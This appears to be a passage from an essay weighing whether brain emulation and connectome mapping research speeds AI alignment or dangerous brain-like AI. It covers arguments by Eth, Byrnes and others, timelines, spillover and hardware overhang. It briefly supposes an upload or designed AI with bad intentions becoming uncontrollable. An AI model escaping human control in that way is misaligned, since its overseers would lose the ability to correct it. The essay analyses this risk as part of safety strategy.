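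Eth would rather have uploads before designed AI, as long as pursuing them doesn't make brain-like AI more likely to come first. Fast uploads could work on aligning the designed AI that followed. Psychologists also know much about detecting antisocial traits in people, while nobody has comparable experience with designed minds. An upload with bad intentions would probably take longer to become uncontrollable than a designed AI, because a brain is hard to improve.

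The plan relies on a technology that would speed up emulation more than brain-like AI. Eth's candidate is nanoscale probes, which would sit inside a living brain and record the activity of many neurons and synapses at once. Suppose brain-like AI is 30 years away and emulation 33. If probes bring brain-like AI forward by two years and emulation by seven, emulation arrives in 26 years and brain-like AI in 28. Eth expects these two technologies to arrive close together, so a small speedup could change their order. Designed AI is more likely to come much earlier or much later than emulation, so the same speedup probably wouldn't change which comes first.

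The argument is weakest where it assumes that probes would help brain-like AI so little. Eth argues that an emulation needs details, while brain-like AI needs general principles, which researchers might find in other ways. But a device that records how synapses change in a living brain would be an excellent tool for finding the principles of learning. If probes also brought brain-like AI forward by seven years, the order would stay the same and the more dangerous technology would arrive in 23 years.

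### Is it safe to map the wiring?

Byrnes also wants to speed up some brain research, but of a different kind. In 2023 he argued that connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, is good for AI safety on balance because different parts of the brain do different jobs. He thinks the cortex and a few other regions run large, fairly uniform learning systems, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small circuits that produce hunger, fear, loneliness and concern for others.

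If people work out the brain's learning systems first, they will be able to build a powerful AI without knowing how to make it compassionate. Byrnes hopes they will understand the circuits behind human drives first, ideally long before. Neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms now mostly study the cortex. He estimates that the regions that interest him contain a few thousand groups of neurons, and that researchers carefully describe about ten of them a year. At that pace, 3,000 groups would take 300 years.

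A wiring map would help researchers choose which groups to study. Byrnes expects it to reveal much less about learning, because it shows the connections a brain has formed but not how the brain formed them. He also thinks a larger map would add little about the cortex, because scientists have already published a great deal about it, including detailed maps of small pieces.

Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They point out that the best existing maps of mammal brains leave out the deep regions most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Maps of those regions might help researchers design better reward functions, the rules that define which results count as good when an AI is trained. Their support is not entirely independent, because Marblestone had commented on a draft of Byrnes's essay.

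The essay against emulation research led to a long exchange with Byrnes, in which its author remained doubtful. People have often claimed that their work would speed up AI slightly and alignment a lot, and the author thinks the results have usually been bad. The author also doubts that research can explain how a mind's values stay stable as it becomes smarter while avoiding the core of how intelligence works. Byrnes replied that past failures are a reason to examine each proposal harshly, but not to reject them all. Almost any published alignment research might help capabilities a little, so refusing to accept any such risk would end the research.

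Byrnes has the better argument about mapping alone, because he names the knowledge he wants and explains why AI companies wouldn't produce it anyway. But his argument doesn't justify a project to create Ines. He agrees with the essay about projects to build a whole human emulation, because he expects anyone who knew enough to build one would already know enough to build brain-like AI. Creating Ines would also require the learning rules that he hopes a wiring map won't reveal.

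### Does progress in other AI make this irrelevant?

AI systems that are not modelled on brains have improved so quickly that spillover may now add little. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* supports this view, finding almost no overlap between the likely dates for AGI and for human emulation. It also predicts that emulations will cost far more than AI systems for the same amount of thinking, even after engineers simplify them, so AI companies would have little reason to use one directly.

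The amounts of money also differ enormously. According to the review *Digital minds in 2025*, the Astera Institute plans to spend at least $600 million over ten years on how the brain produces consciousness, thought and intelligent behaviour. That averages at least $60 million a year, while hundreds of billions of dollars are going into AI.

But finding a useful idea can take few resources, and AI companies could quickly run it on the chips they already own. Eth calls this danger a "hardware overhang", in which a new kind of AI is immediately powerful because so much computing capacity already exists. Rapid progress in ordinary AI makes a discovery from brain research less necessary, but the data centres built for that progress would make such a discovery more dangerous.

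AI developers still seem to have something to learn from the brain. A teenager has heard perhaps 100 million words, while the largest language models train on trillions. Some brain researchers want others to use their findings. In his article for Asimov Press, Max Schons describes emulation as a tool for studying nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". A neuroscientist at Flourish, which has reportedly raised $500 million, has said the company is looking for the brain's core algorithm.

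In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, Byrnes discussed why brain-inspired methods might be the most plausible route to AGI. In 2023 he had predicted that language models and their successors would stop improving before they could transform the world. Progress since then counts against that prediction and makes brain-like AI less likely to come first, though today's methods could still stall eventually.

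Even if spillover is now unlikely to matter, this does little to make emulation a better plan, because brain research would produce partial results before a complete emulation. Suppose AI companies could start using discoveries from brain research in 2035, and the first human upload would be ready in 2048. If AGI would otherwise arrive before 2035, neither makes any difference. If it would arrive between 2035 and 2048, the research could bring it forward, but uploads would come too late to help. Uploads could help only if AGI would otherwise arrive after 2048, and by then AI companies would have had thirteen years to use the discoveries.

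A long pause in AI development would give uploads their best chance, but spillover could also do the most harm then. With large training runs banned, an idea for building AI on a modest computer would be especially valuable to anyone who wanted to break the rules. Regulators might have to restrict brain research as well as AI research, which would be hard to do while paying scientists to build an upload.

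The possible benefit is also so small that a little spillover could cancel it. The same 2026 assessment very roughly estimates that investing $100 million in emulation before AGI would reduce existential risk by about 3 in a million. A discovery that raised the risk by more than that would make the investment harmful.

Embryo selection largely avoids spillover, although the children could still grow up to build AI. The method relies on statistical links between genes and test scores, so nobody has to find out how neurons learn.
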